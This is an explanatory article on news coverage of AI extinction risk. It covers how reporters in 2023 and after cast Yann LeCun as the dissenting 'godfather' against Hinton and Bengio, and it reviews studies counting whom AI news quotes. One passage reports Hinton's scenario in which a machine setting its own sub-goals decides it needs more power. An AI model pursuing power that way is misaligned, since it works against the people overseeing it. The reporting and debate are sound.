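# Yann LeCun as the skeptic in news coverage of AI extinction risk

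## LeCun, Hinton and Bengio before and after the extinction warnings of 2023

Yann LeCun, born in 1960, is a French-American computer scientist and a professor at New York University. From 2013 to 2025 he also worked for Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021). He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. LeCun did not sign it, and since then news reports on the danger have often quoted him as the pioneer who disagrees.

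Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Journalists often call this "existential risk," though strictly that term also includes catastrophes that people survive but can never reverse.

### The Turing Award and the "godfathers"

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, gives the Turing Award every year. On 27 March 2019 it announced that LeCun, Hinton and Bengio would share the 2018 award and its $1 million prize, which Google funded, for their work on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modeled on brain cells. Each connection between units has an adjustable number, called a weight. The network learns from examples by changing its weights until its answers improve, rather than following rules that programmers wrote. Learning is "deep" when the network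 has many layers of units.

Neural networks were unpopular for a long time. When Hinton started graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had left the field with the impression that they were nonsense. "People thought I was just completely crazy," he recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. Hinton later helped develop backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates the error at a network's output and passes it back toward the input, so that each weight can be adjusted to reduce it. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which repeat the same small feature detector across a whole image, so a network that can recognize a pen stroke in one corner can recognize it anywhere. Bengio came up with word embeddings, which let neural networks work with text by representing each word as a pattern of activity over many units.

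The three were also colleagues. LeCun read Hinton's work as a student, decided that "this was the man I needed to meet" and became a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory in Toronto. Bengio and LeCun worked together at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. Most other researchers accepted neural networks only in 2012, when Hinton and two students won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in identifying objects in photographs, by a wide margin.

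The "godfather" nickname predates the Turing Award that the three shared. On the day the award was announced, Bloomberg News' *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019) reported that people often called them the "Godfathers of Deep Learning". The ACM called them "the Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution", according to NYU Shanghai's *Yann LeCun Wins A.M Turing Award, Computing’s Highest Honor*. A week later, Vanian (2019), in Fortune's newsletter *Eye on A.I*, used "godfathers of deep learning" as if readers would know it. Bloomberg's headline already had "artificial intelligence" where the article had "deep learning", and the broader phrase stuck. The group it refers to has never been quite fixed. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023) called Hinton "the godfather" and Bengio "another so-called godfather". SiliconANGLE's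 *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) reserved the title for Hinton and described LeCun as someone who had worked under him.

The nickname "godfathers of AI" matters for coverage of extinction risk because it singles out LeCun, Hinton and Bengio and gives them equal standing. When two of them warn and the third does not, the founders of the field seem to split two to one, whatever the thousands of other researchers think. The nickname also implies broader expertise than their Turing Award recognized. The ACM honored them for making neural networks work, which is good evidence that they understand the technology but much weaker evidence that any of them can foresee where it leads. Hinton told the BBC that he was an expert on the science and not on policy.

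### LeCun's posts and who ran FAIR

LeCun received his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and, after his time in Toronto, joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in 1988. Banks soon used his convolutional networks in cash machines to read the numbers on checks. In 1996 he became head of image processing research at AT&T Labs. After a brief fellowship at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, he joined NYU as a professor in 2003.

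In 2013 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, recruited LeCun to build a research laboratory, later known as FAIR (Facebook AI Research). In a Facebook post on 9 December, LeCun announced that he would direct the laboratory and remain at NYU part-time (quoted in Drobnis, 2013, *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*). He worked at both the company and the university for the next 12 years. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he co-founded on leaving Meta.

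Press accounts often confuse LeCun's two successive jobs at the company. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*, a short biography, lists him as founding director of FAIR from 2013 to 2017 and as chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. This matches a January 2018 Quartz report that LeCun was stepping down as head of FAIR and that Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, would succeed him and also take over the group that put AI into Facebook's products. LeCun kept control of the research direction, while Pesenti took over daily operations. LeCun told Quartz that he was "quite happy" to give up managing more than a hundred researchers, along with his role as the company's AI evangelist.

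Pesenti left in June 2022. Meta (2022) then identified Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun as FAIR's leaders. Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, took charge of Meta's whole AI research network in March 2023, as The Logic reported when she resigned two years later. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, also described her as FAIR's leader for those two years.

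| Period | LeCun's title | In charge of FAIR |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 to January 2018 | Director of FAIR | LeCun |
| January 2018 to June 2022 | Chief AI scientist | Pesenti, with LeCun setting research direction at the handover |
| June 2022 to March 2023 | Chief AI scientist | Pineau, Bordes and LeCun, as Meta described it |
| March 2023 to May 2025 | Chief AI scientist | Pineau |

These dates show that SiliconANGLE was wrong to write that LeCun became chief AI scientist in 2013, and that eWeek's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup* was wrong to say he had led FAIR ever since its founding. Communications of the ACM still called him director of AI research in 2019, more than a year after he had handed over the post. Reuters had the order right, but reported five years as director and seven as chief scientist, when the periods were closer to four and eight.

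When the extinction warnings came in the spring of 2023, LeCun was a very senior scientist at Meta but did not manage its laboratory, FAIR. A report from that time that calls him the head of FAIR overstates his authority inside the company but not his tie to it, since Meta employed him under either title.

LeCun's tie to Meta raises the issue of disclosure, which means telling the reader about a source's job or financial interest. Weighing that interest is a further step, in which the journalist considers whether it bears on what the source says. Disclosure is awkward in LeCun's case because he has had two posts. Describing him as "a professor at New York University" has been accurate since 2003, but that description alone leaves out Meta. Bloomberg's article on the prize gave both posts, and noted that Hinton worked for Google and that Bengio had co-founded a company, Element AI. All three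 had ties to industry in 2019, and Bengio also advised Microsoft.

Meta, LeCun's employer, had an interest in the argument about AI danger partly because it released its Llama models with open weights, meaning that it published the trained parameters so that anyone could download, run and modify the models. LeCun and Meta usually call this "open source". Hinton, LeCun's old colleague, called the practice "crazy" in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* in December 2024, arguing that one malicious person could retrain a powerful model to help design something like Covid.

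### What they worried about in 2019

The three did not focus on extinction in their interviews about the Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio told Bloomberg that they feared weapons that find and attack targets without human input, but expected the benefits of deep learning to outweigh its harms. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that governments could use AI to track people and control their behavior, and that companies might rely on it for decisions while ignoring the bias in their algorithms.

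They already differed on how far the technology would go. Hinton believed deep learning would eventually give computers human-like or even superhuman intelligence, though he would not say when. Bengio thought general intelligence needed new ideas about how learning works, and that "it might take a very long time". LeCun told the same magazine that the smartest AI systems had "less common sense than a house cat".

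Hinton later said in the Nobel interview that he had always thought superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) was a long way off, a problem for later, and that he wished he had worried sooner. In 2023, then, Hinton and Bengio moved away from a position much nearer to LeCun's, a shift that reports omit when they present the three as long-standing camps.

### March to May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict text. The chatbot's abilities surprised many people who had worked on neural networks for decades.

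In March 2023 Elon Musk and dozens of people in the AI field signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling for a halt to work on anything more advanced than the ChatGPT of the day so that developers could put robust safety measures in place. Bengio, who in 2019 had thought human-level AI might be very far away, was one of the signatories. The BBC quoted him as explaining that an "unexpected acceleration" in AI systems meant that "we need to take a step back".

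Hinton did not sign the letter. On 1 May The New York Times reported that Hinton, 75, had left Google and that a part of him regretted his life's work. He told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "I think they soon may be". He had changed his mind because many copies of a digital system can run on the same weights, learn separately and share what they learn immediately, while people have to teach each other slowly. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

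Hinton also described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone, in his example Vladimir Putin, lets machines set their own sub-goals, the intermediate steps toward a task. A machine might then settle on "I need to get more power", since power helps with almost any task. Hinton and Bengio were now both worried, but they disagreed on what to do. Hinton opposed a pause because he expected AI to do more good than harm in the shorter term, and he thought China would take a big lead if American developers stopped.

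The New York Times reported that Hinton had quit Google so that he could speak freely, and his departure soon became a story about a scientist who resigned to sound the alarm. Hinton himself told the BBC that week that it was time to retire. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, he said that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn about AI. He added that he had deliberately stressed the existential threat because people already recognized the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. He also told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, and that "they're more credible if I don't work for Google". His remark is a clear argument for disclosing a source's employer, and it applies to LeCun at Meta as much as to Hinton at Google.

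On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than a hundred professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio were the most prominent scientists on the list. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign.

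The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how AI would kill anyone. A person who thought extinction unlikely could still sign it if the chance seemed large enough to deserve attention. Hinton held a position of this kind. In the Nobel interview he guessed that there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within about 20 years. He said it was crazy to claim either that everything would be fine or that machines would inevitably take over. A headline that sets "AI will end humanity" against "no, it won't" therefore misstates at least one side.

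Others besides LeCun objected. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, criticized the attention to runaway machines, particularly when it came from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies building them. Critics at Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms. Other critics suspected the companies of seeking publicity, or regulation that would suit them. Reporters who wanted a dissenting voice in June 2023 had several to choose from, but LeCun had the advantage of being one of the three "godfathers of AI", along with Hinton and Bengio.

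### "Designated skeptic" as a claim about the press

Calling LeCun the designated skeptic means claiming that journalists turn to him, more than to other critics, for the opposing view in stories about extinction. Whether this is true does not depend on whether he is right about AI. Establishing it requires counting whom journalists quote and examining the role LeCun plays in the articles where he appears. A few memorable quotations are not enough, because people remember the articles in which he contradicts his famous friends and forget those in which he does not appear.

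A high count also would not prove that the coverage was unfair. The usual complaint would be false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or the experts are not evenly split. An article that gives Hinton and LeCun one paragraph each creates false balance only if researchers clearly lean to one side and readers come away thinking that they do not.

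## How news reports cast LeCun as the dissenter

Reporters began setting LeCun against Hinton and Bengio on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* introduced all three as the "godfathers of AI" and reported that Hinton and Bengio supported the statement, but that LeCun, "who also works at Meta", thought the warnings overblown. It quoted his tweet that AI researchers mostly responded to "these prophecies of doom" with "face palming". LeCun's missing signature was news because the other two had signed, and the New York Times added in parentheses that he "had not signed as of Tuesday", in a passage that Slashdot's *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reproduced.

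News reports did not yet consistently cast LeCun as the dissenter. On 31 May, Pringle (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* that the three godfathers, including LeCun, "aren't thrilled" with how AI is evolving. Meta then held a press event in Paris, and two weeks after Pringle's article another Fortune reporter presented LeCun as the godfather who "begs to differ".

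### Meta's press event of 13 June 2023

Meta invited journalists to Paris on Tuesday 13 June to see its latest AI research. The main exhibit was an image model, which Meta's *I-JEPA* (2023) presented as the first based on a key part of LeCun's vision for more human-like AI. The timing was good for publicity because Viva Tech, a large technology fair, opened in the city the next day, and the European Parliament was about to vote on its AI Act. The BBC, Fortune, MIT Technology Review and the news agency AFP all sent reporters.

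The BBC's report, which 21st Century Chronicle reprinted, opened with LeCun dismissing some experts' fears of a threat to humanity as "preposterously ridiculous". His full remark, further down, was about the narrower fear that scientists will switch on a superintelligent system and it will take over the world "within minutes". When the BBC asked about this, he said that progress would come in steps, perhaps with an AI as powerful as a rat's brain along the way, and that such a system would still run in a data center "with an off switch".

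Kahn (2023), who was there for Fortune, reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* that LeCun called it "just preposterous" to think people might create a superintelligence by accident and lose control of it before they noticed. Kahn may have shortened the sentence that the BBC printed, or LeCun may have said something similar twice. Heikkilä (2023), writing for MIT Technology Review in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, described champagne on a rooftop with a view of the Eiffel Tower and reported that LeCun applied "preposterously ridiculous" to the broader idea that a superintelligent AI will take over the world.

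All three outlets therefore got the remark from the same company event, and two of them used it again. A second Fortune story, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), cited Tuesday's press event. It also quoted the off-switch answer LeCun had given to the BBC, so Taylor probably worked from the BBC's report. Heikkilä's colleague Will Douglas Heaven quoted the remark in a long feature on extinction risk, dating it to "last week" without mentioning Meta's event. Low (2023) copied the feature onto a blog as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*.

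AFP's reporter heard LeCun in the same place, but *Meta guru says ChatGPT-style AI is out-of-date* (2023) led with his view that generative AI had reached a dead end. It quoted him as saying that "AI and machine learning really sucks" and included no quotation about extinction. Meta provided LeCun as a speaker, but the journalists chose which of his opinions to report.

As other outlets retold the story, they gradually dropped the details of where LeCun had spoken. Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* named the Meta event and combined the BBC's quotations with a phrase that also appears in Kahn's newsletter. NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* (2023) credited the BBC but left out the event. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* (2023) put the BBC's quotations beside a picture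 of him at Viva Tech, a separate appearance that produced its own headline, *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* (2023). LeCun had told the BBC that people would not build a system they knew to be unsafe, not that AI was absolutely safe. In July ABC News reported that LeCun "told the MIT Technology Review" that fear of an AI takeover was preposterously ridiculous, which would have led a reader to picture an interview with the magazine. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) excerpted that passage.

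The number of outlets that printed the phrase is therefore a poor guide to how many journalists sought LeCun out. Someone who saw it on NDTV in June and ABC in July could easily think he had said it twice. Meta had picked the guests and the speaker, and its open-weights models gave it an interest in the argument. Nothing suggests that Meta wrote the line for him. He had posted the "face palming" tweet before the event, and he used the word "preposterous" again in October. But Meta did put him in front of reporters two weeks after the extinction statement, when they had good reason to want a skeptic.

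### "However, one of the trio"

In these reports, the writer describes a warning, mentions the Turing Award or the "godfathers" nickname, and then introduces LeCun with a "but" or a "however". IBTimes UK's *AI pioneers claim AI could bring about the extinction of humanity* followed the BBC's May story closely and changed "But Prof LeCun" to "However, Prof LeCun". TechSpot introduced him with "But not everyone believes this is true". Digital Trends put his comments in "stark contrast" to those of Hinton and Bengio, and Heikkilä put him in "stark opposition" to them.

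The sentence was still in use 18 months later. On 27 December 2024 The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported that Hinton now saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. After explaining who the three godfathers were, the article introduced LeCun with the words "However, one of the trio, Yann LeCun", and reported that he had played down the threat and said AI "could actually save humanity from extinction". The Guardian presented this as an earlier statement, not as a response to Hinton's new odds. The article gives a probability and a time limit for Hinton's view but neither for LeCun's, so readers cannot tell how far apart the two men are. Once a writer has described a trio and given the view of the two who are worried, only LeCun can supply the other view.

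The Financial Times reversed the roles in October 2023. It interviewed LeCun before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and led with his complaint that early regulation would strengthen the biggest technology companies. Halfway through, it briefly summarized Hinton and Bengio's alarm as the contrast, without quoting them. Even so, the next paragraph began "However, LeCun dismissed", and said he found it "preposterous" that AI might kill humanity "by design or default". That idea is much broader than a takeover within minutes, so the outlets that had carelessly stretched his June remark had not misjudged his opinion.

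The table compares nine reports from 2023.

| Report | How it labels LeCun | His place in it | Who stands opposite | Other named skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, June | "Godfather"; chief AI scientist at Meta | Main speaker | Hinton, Bengio; a UK government adviser | None |
| Kahn, 14 June | Meta's chief AI scientist; "prominent A.I. optimist" | Main speaker | Hinton, Bengio and other "doomers" | Marc Andreessen |
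| Taylor, 15 June | "Godfather"; Meta scientist; NYU professor | Headline and second half | Chief executives, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Hinton, Bengio | None |
| Digital Trends, June | "AI pioneer"; Meta's chief AI scientist | Main speaker | Hinton, Bengio | None |
| NDTV, 17 June | "Godfather"; Meta's top scientist | Main speaker | Hinton, Bengio | None |
| Heikkilä, 19 June | Meta's chief AI scientist; Turing Award winner | Main speaker | Hinton, Bengio | Meredith Whittaker, Joelle Pineau |
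| Heaven, June | Chief scientist at Meta; Turing Award winner | One sentence | Hinton, Bengio, Dan Hendrycks and others | Six, including Whittaker and Andrew Ng |
| ABC News, July | Chief AI scientist at Meta; a "luminary" | Opens the turn to the skeptics | Stuart Russell, Dan Hendrycks | Sarah Myers West |
| Financial Times, October | Meta's chief AI scientist; a leading researcher | Main speaker | Hinton, Bengio; unnamed critics | None |

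Five of the nine reports name LeCun as the only skeptic, but they are weaker evidence for the "designated skeptic" than their number suggests, because some are retellings. Digital Trends and NDTV relied on the BBC, and Taylor probably did too. The other two, the BBC and the Financial Times, were reporting what LeCun had just told them. Heaven and ABC News set out to cover the whole dispute and found other critics.

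Taylor's article is a clearer case of a reporter using LeCun as a counterweight, because her news, a survey of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit, had nothing to do with him. Of those executives, 42% thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, while the other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried". Taylor went to LeCun for the opposing view even though most of the executives were already skeptics.

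Close reading can show how journalists present LeCun as the dissenter, but not how often they do so, because he appears in all nine reports and the Guardian's, and the comparison excluded stories without him. It also can't show why a reporter chose him. The reporter may have tried other critics first and failed to reach them.

### Why reporters turn to him

Research on expert sources offers some likely reasons. Leidecker-Sandmann, Promies and Lehmkuhl (2025), in *Female expertise in public discourses*, summarize the "expert factors" that make a scientist valuable to journalists, including scientific reputation, previous media experience, communication skills, strength of opinion and availability. Krause and Gilles (2026), in *Expertise as contingency-reduction*, similarly conclude from earlier studies that reporters want people from prestigious institutions who can talk at short notice, speak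 directly, are willing to make predictions and do not qualify their statements too much.

LeCun fits the role of dissenter unusually well. In June 2023 he predicted that large language models would fall out of use within a few years, a bolder forecast than most scientists would give reporters. His comparisons are short and need no explanation. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* opened its account of the Financial Times interview with his view that AI has less capacity to learn than a cat. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the worries were "complete BS", and 80 Level used the phrase in its headline, *Chief Meta Researcher Describes Concerns Over AI as "Complete BS"*.

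Other skeptics gave more cautious answers, which were harder for reporters to set against a warning about human extinction. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab, told Heaven that he was "keeping an open mind" and that "right now" he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at NYU, said he was not that concerned "at least for now".

Meta also helped make him easy to reach that week. He spoke at the company's event on Tuesday and at Viva Tech on Wednesday, and on Thursday, according to Renaissance Numérique's *"OFF-The-Record Meeting" with Yann LeCun* (2023), Meta and that French think tank were hosting a private meeting with him. Journalists interviewed for *From impact metrics and open science to communicating research* described how much they depend on press officers, and one spoke of going back to "sources that I rely on". Some newsrooms return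 to the same sources more than others. Krause and Gilles counted long interviews with academics about the war in Ukraine on two German news programs and found that one used 16 academics for 20 interviews, while the other used six for 17.

Reputation is a less certain explanation than it seems. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that some recent German studies link a scientist's publication record to the chance of being quoted, while others find no link. But for stories about extinction, LeCun has the same prize as the people he contradicts, which is more useful than a long publication list. Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, is at least as quotable. "Ghost stories are contagious," she told Heaven, and Heikkilä used the line near the top of her newsletter. But a reporter who quotes Whittaker against Hinton has to explain who she is and why her judgment should count against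 his, whereas a reporter who quotes LeCun can introduce him as "one of the trio."

The word "designated" may still suggest more planning than there was. Media researchers use the term "opportune witness" for a source whom a journalist picks to voice a view the journalist already wants in the story. In *Mein Text, meine Meinung, meine Wissenschaftlerin* ("My text, my opinion, my scientist"), 16 print journalists said that they did not consistently use scientists this way, and that a scientist's position often mattered less than how well the person suited the medium. They were describing their own motives, so their account should be treated with some caution. Their account is plausible for the BBC's report from Paris, where LeCun was the speaker on offer, but harder to apply to the Guardian's story, which needed someone who disagreed with Hinton.

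### Skeptics with other reasons

Reporters also cited other skeptics. On 4 June 2023, nine days before it heard LeCun at the Paris event, AFP ran *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), a story built around Gary Marcus, who was not a Turing Award winner. *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* (2023), The Star's reprint of the BBC's May story, cites Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued on LeCun's side in a public debate in Toronto on 22 June, but none of the seven June reports in the table mentions her.

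Some of the alternatives to LeCun also worked at Meta. Pineau was its vice president of AI research. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, called fears about AI a "moral panic" just before the Bletchley Park summit, as Fortune (2023) reported. A story that quotes either of them alongside LeCun has two skeptics from the same company.

The skeptics also disagree about what is wrong with the warnings. In June LeCun argued mainly from engineering. He said nobody has invented human-level AI yet, so asking how to make it safe is like asking someone in 1930 to make a turbojet safe, and engineers later made turbojets very reliable. He said there was "no question" that machines would one day surpass people.

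Pineau objected to the arithmetic. She told Heikkilä that people usually compare risks by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do. If the harm of extinction is infinite, then even a tiny probability gives an infinite product, and extinction outweighs every other danger. Her objection works against anyone who treats the harm as infinite, but not against someone who considers it very large but finite and thinks the probability is substantial. The argument with that person is about how likely extinction is.

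Whittaker told Heaven that there was no more evidence of an existential threat than there had been in 1950, and that the belief resembled religious fervor more than science. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data and Society, thought that talk of extinction let people ignore harm that AI was already doing. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, pointed to a commercial motive, since companies that want their products to seem powerful benefit when people fear those products. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) made a version of this argument three years later. LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also suspected the companies' motives, but they thought the companies wanted regulation that would shut out competitors.

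Marcus and Ng are milder skeptics. Marcus found the extinction scenarios too vague to worry about for the moment, but he had been calling for caution about the speed of AI development since ChatGPT appeared. Ng joked in 2015 that he worried about evil AI as little as he worried about overpopulation on Mars. By 2023 he was consulting people to learn more and expected AI to cause "massive problems", though he still could not see how it would lead to extinction.

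These differences matter most for policy. LeCun told the BBC that he was not against regulation and wanted separate rules for each use of AI, but he told the Financial Times that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, also doubted the extinction forecasts and called much of the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". But all the experts ABC News interviewed, including Myers West, wanted the government to regulate AI, whether or not they believed in extreme risk. ABC did not interview LeCun and took his quotation from MIT Technology Review. Readers who see only LeCun's dissent could easily conclude that people who doubt the extinction risk also want governments to leave AI research alone.

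## Counts of who is quoted in AI news

Measuring how often journalists quote LeCun would require a content analysis, which codes a defined sample of texts by fixed rules and counts the results. Several teams have done this for AI news, but only one of their published counts gives a figure for LeCun, and its sample ends in 2021, before the extinction warnings.

### Canadian newspapers, 2012 to 2021

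In *Entraîner l'actualité* ("Training the News"), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues collected 7,244 articles from La Presse, Le Devoir, the Globe and Mail, the Toronto Star and Maclean's. They used software that picks out names to count how often each person appeared.

| Name | Mentions | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 491 | 344 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 190 | 117 |
| Stephen Hawking | 71 | 63 |
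| Jean-François Gagné, co-founder of Element AI | 65 | 32 |
| Joelle Pineau | 48 | 30 |
| Yann LeCun | 24 | 15 |

Bengio appeared in about 23 times as many articles as LeCun, and Hinton in nearly eight times as many. The Terminator, with 79 mentions, came up more than three times as often as LeCun.

Much of this gap is probably due to location. Bengio worked in Montreal and Hinton in Toronto, where most of these publications are based, while LeCun worked in New York. The figures also count mentions, not quotations, so listing LeCun among the Turing Award winners counts as much as quoting him from an interview. They show that LeCun was a minor figure in Canadian coverage before 2022, but they are weak evidence about British or American newspapers after the extinction statement.

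The choice of articles can greatly change such results. Dandurand and colleagues cite an earlier study by Roberge, Morin and Senneville that found Bengio in 93% of La Presse's articles on AI. In the larger sample, he appeared in at most 15% of La Presse's articles, because the newspaper supplied 2,295 articles and he appeared in only 344 across all five publications. The earlier study presumably defined an article on AI much more narrowly. The larger sample's search terms were broad enough to match video game reviews and stories about a financial company called iA.

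The team also interviewed 14 journalists. One freelancer said that reporters with a deadline the next day call people who already take their calls and whose answers they can predict. German print journalists mostly denied choosing scientists this way. If the freelancer's habit is common, it could easily lead reporters to keep quoting the same dissenter, though in Canada it seems to have favored Bengio.

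*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), an English summary of the research, describes Bengio and Hinton as advocates of AI development and Hawking as the most-cited critic. Hawking, a physicist, had warned that AI could end the human race, so the best-known dissenter in Canadian AI news in those years was someone raising the alarm. LeCun could become the dissenting "godfather" only after Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds.

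### German newspapers after ChatGPT

In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues counted quotations instead of mentions. They studied 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Software extracted people's names from the articles. A coder then kept only the people an article quoted, directly or indirectly, and recorded where they worked and what kind of expertise they offered.

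This left 1,247 quoted actors in 689 articles, counting each person once per article. Of these, 30.07% came from business, 29.83% from science and 11.95% from politics. Elon Musk appeared most often, with 33 appearances, followed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with 32, each less than 3% of the total. Only 145 people, or 17%, appeared in more than one article.

More than four in five people on the German newspapers' list appeared only once, so the papers did not rely on a small fixed panel of experts. LeCun was not among the names that stood out. The 145 people who appeared more than once were 17% of the total, which implies about 850 different people. This looser group of regulars must therefore account for more than 500 of the 1,247 appearances, or roughly two-fifths.

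This is good evidence against a fixed panel in stories about chatbots, but not in stories about extinction. The researchers excluded AI articles that did not mention language models, and counted only people who commented on those models. LeCun's comments on extinction are often about machines that do not exist yet, so an article in which he discussed only those machines could fall outside the sample.

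LeCun could also account for a small share of all quoted appearances in AI news but a very large share of those by people who doubt the extinction risk. In a hypothetical count of 1,200 appearances, suppose that 60 were by such skeptics and that 24 of those 60 were LeCun's. He would supply 40% of the skeptical appearances but only 2% of the total, which would put him behind Musk and Altman.

The German results suggest that the mix of speakers changes with the story. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, newspapers mostly quoted people who used the technology or felt its effects. In April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a pause, people with practical skill in building AI made up 35.1% of speakers and those offering moral judgments 18.3%, while users and affected people fell to 15.3%. Lüders and colleagues think the letter may explain the change, which did not last. A study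 that pools 17 months of chatbot stories would average out a similar burst of interest in LeCun.

LeCun's two jobs also make him hard to classify. He would probably count under business in an article that called him Meta's chief AI scientist and under science in one that called him an NYU professor. Business led science by only three appearances, 375 to 372, so classifying a handful of people with posts in both differently could reverse the order.

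### Insiders and skeptics in The New York Times

American coverage appears to rely much more heavily on industry sources. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, with the other 33% spread across government, universities, civil society and all other groups. Of everyone mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in the industry and only 3.5% in civil society organizations.

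Barakat also found that the newspaper typically presented industry employees as "experts" on what a technology could do, but a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Academics and people from non-profits appeared less often, and usually as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they argued.

As a Meta employee, LeCun would belong to the 67%, but in stories about extinction he had the contrarian role that Barakat associates with outsiders, so he fits neither group. The word "skeptic" also covers opposite positions. The outsiders in Barakat's examples warned that AI could destroy jobs, spread disinformation and disrupt elections, whereas LeCun doubted the warning that AI could cause human extinction. A study that counted them all as skeptics would make LeCun look like part of a large and varied group of critics, most of whom disagree with him about how dangerous AI is.

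The 67% figure needs some caution because Barakat gives no number of articles and covers only three months of one newspaper. It is also much higher than the figure in an older British study, summarized in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. In eight months of AI coverage by six British outlets, a third of articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives the same 33% as a share of unique sources, which is a different measure. Industry features more than universities in both the British and American figures, but they can't show whether the imbalance has grown.

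Quoting an industry source does not always make coverage positive. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies were generally cautious about AI, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This is a reason to record whether LeCun is quoted alone or alongside a critic. His case is slightly different, though, because in extinction stories he is reassuring readers about a danger rather than praising a Meta product.

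The longest of these studies, the conference paper *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026), covers five Dutch newspapers over 75 years. Its abstract reports a shift in the types of expert the newspapers used and in the experts' nationality and gender, but doesn't give the size or direction of the shift. If newspapers now quote more foreign experts, LeCun may have become more visible in the Netherlands for reasons unrelated to extinction risk.

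### Extinction stories up to May 2023

Horváthová (2025), *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, is the closest match to this subject. A keyword search for AI as an existential risk in British newspapers returned 423 articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release. Horváthová read them, discarded accidental matches and kept 196 from 33 newspapers. Most of these mentioned the risk only in passing.

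The thesis then analyzes the language of five articles and does not count speakers across the 196. Horváthová chose the five for their variety, so they can't show what is typical, but they do show that newspapers could include doubt without quoting a dissenting "godfather". The Guardian published an opinion piece by the novelist Stephen Marche, who rejected the apocalyptic warnings, and The Times published an article by two Oxford professors, who argued that humans were still in control.

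Horváthová's sample ends on 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement and two weeks before LeCun spoke to reporters in Paris. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) uses a sample that ends a day later. It compares 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, using software to classify what each sentence about AI described. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warning language became about three times as common. Statements by speakers and references to leaders also took up a larger share. So reporters were publishing more warnings and probably quoting more people about AI by the time LeCun became the dissenter, but the study did not count individual speakers.

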